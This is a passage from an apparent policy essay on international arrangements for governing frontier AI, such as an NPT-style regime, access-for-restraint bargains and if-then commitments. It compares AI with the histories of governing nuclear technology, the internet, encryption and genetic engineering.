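They favour this design partly because powerful countries might accept it, since it would preserve their advantage without letting inspectors into their own military programmes. They found no clear case of major powers giving up a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons is not a clear exception, because the countries that mattered already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. The treaty also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. The United States accepted limits on missile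 defences while they did not work well, and withdrew when they began to look feasible. This record gives reason to doubt that the promises of 2026 will grow into a lasting limit on the leaders.

In late 2026 the first part of NPT+ exists only as American chip controls, and the second, norms of use, has barely started. The two parts also conflict. The norms require agreement between the United States and China, but China is the main target of the controls and has little reason to help enforce a system designed to keep it behind. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor quoted by Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union built the nuclear suppliers' group together, and neither was trying to deny the other a bomb.

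NPT+ would also need a promise not to publish the weights of the most capable AI models, the equivalent of the nuclear powers' promise not to pass on their weapons. The reported results of the Shenzhen meeting include no such promise.

Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves doubt that the design would be sufficient. It works best if the leaders' wish for more power eventually levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, another warhead was worth little, so they could agree on limits. If a better AI model always brings a large advantage, the leaders will keep taking risks even if there are only a few of them. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he expects no such levelling off. The system could also weaken as exporters lobby for sales and governments overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, for example, strict Western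 controls on exports to communist countries gave way to a much looser arrangement. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of NPT+, inspected limits and a single international developer is the most feasible.

### Access in return for restraint

Several writers have proposed bargains for AI modelled on Atoms for Peace, including one called "Chips for Peace". A country would get the benefits of advanced AI in return for accepting safety rules or agreeing not to build the most dangerous systems itself.

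Atoms for Peace, the US programme to share civilian nuclear technology, helped to create the IAEA, but it also sped up some weapons programmes, including India's. Giving a country chips would carry a similar risk, because the country could use them to train any model it liked. Selling it access to a model over the internet is safer, since the provider keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, but customers can still use the model's answers to train an imitation.

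Access to foreign AI would also have to convince a country that it does not need its own, as security guarantees did for South Korea and Japan with nuclear weapons. President Park began to doubt the American guarantee when American troops left. A government that runs its hospitals and army on a foreign AI service has similar reason to worry, because the provider or the provider's government could cut it off. The report that IANS summarises predicts that governments will reconsider their dependence on American AI platforms if a major disruption occurs. On 20 November Trump said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he does this, customers in other countries will depend even more on computers they do not control.

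The countries most likely to accept such a bargain are those that could not build a frontier model anyway. They would give up little, as most members of the NPT did, so a long list of signatories would be weak evidence that the offer had changed anyone's plans. China is unlikely to settle for being a customer. Hatz adds that the bargain will work only if the leading country credibly puts safety ahead of speed, which is hard to do during a race, and that using chips as leverage could divide the world into Cold War-style blocs.

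She and her co-author suggest building restraint around "if-then commitments" instead. A developer could continue its work unless tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability agreed in advance, such as helping to make a weapon. This would partly supply the clear line that AI lacks, and countries that distrust each other could adopt the same tests. But Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar promise, which the company removed when competition made it inconvenient, so someone other than the developer needs to enforce the commitment.

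### Four older technologies

Nuclear weapons are only one possible precedent. Vermeer compares AI with four technologies that governments and scientists have tried to govern since 1945. In the table below, the first four columns of answers are his, and the last column summarises what happened.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Military and civilian use | High barriers to entry | Physical parts to control | Outcome |
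|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | yes | yes | yes | yes | ten states built weapons |
| The internet | no | yes | falling over time | yes | engineers agreed on open standards |
| Encryption | yes | yes | no | no | export controls collapsed |
| Genetic engineering | yes | no | no | yes | an early pause held, but a later rule was broken |

Some of the answers are debatable. For example, genetic engineering could help make weapons, but Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject because an international ban already covers them.

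He thinks an "IAEA for AI" could be useful if advanced AI stays expensive, depends on hardware that governments can monitor, and poses risks that everyone recognises. If the risks are small, he would leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as the United States did with the internet. The difficult case is AI that is dangerous and easy to make, because governments will want to restrict it but may be unable to.

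Encryption shows how an attempt at restraint can go wrong. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, failed to stop academics from studying strong codes. It then negotiated a limited security review of their research with them. The agreement weakened as banks, shops and hospitals came to need encryption and felt that officials were ignoring them. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government had dropped most of its export restrictions. By then the restrictions had probably cost American software companies sales, while the users who most worried the government could still get strong encryption. The restrictions had also encouraged engineers to build in weaker codes for export, which left security holes for decades.

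Within a year, an AI capability can go from being hard to obtain, like nuclear weapons, to being easy to copy, like encryption software, once someone publishes a model that has it. A norm would therefore have to influence developers before they release a model, and a government that waited for broad agreement on each new danger would usually act too late.

Genetic engineering is the more encouraging precedent for quick action. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create microbes that cause cancer. Leading scientists called for a temporary halt to certain experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work.

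In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genes, despite his country's regulations and repeated warnings from other researchers. Some colleagues had known and did not stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but scientists could not agree on a new worldwide moratorium. Vermeer points out that the 1975 Asilomar group was smaller, had less money at stake, and could limit itself to technical questions about safety. AI companies today have far more money at stake than the scientists of either period. The Asilomar pause held partly because the scientists who called for it wanted to get back to work and had scheduled a meeting to decide how. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, they also meant to resume, but they had no similar meeting at which rivals, governments and outside scientists would agree on the conditions for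 resuming.
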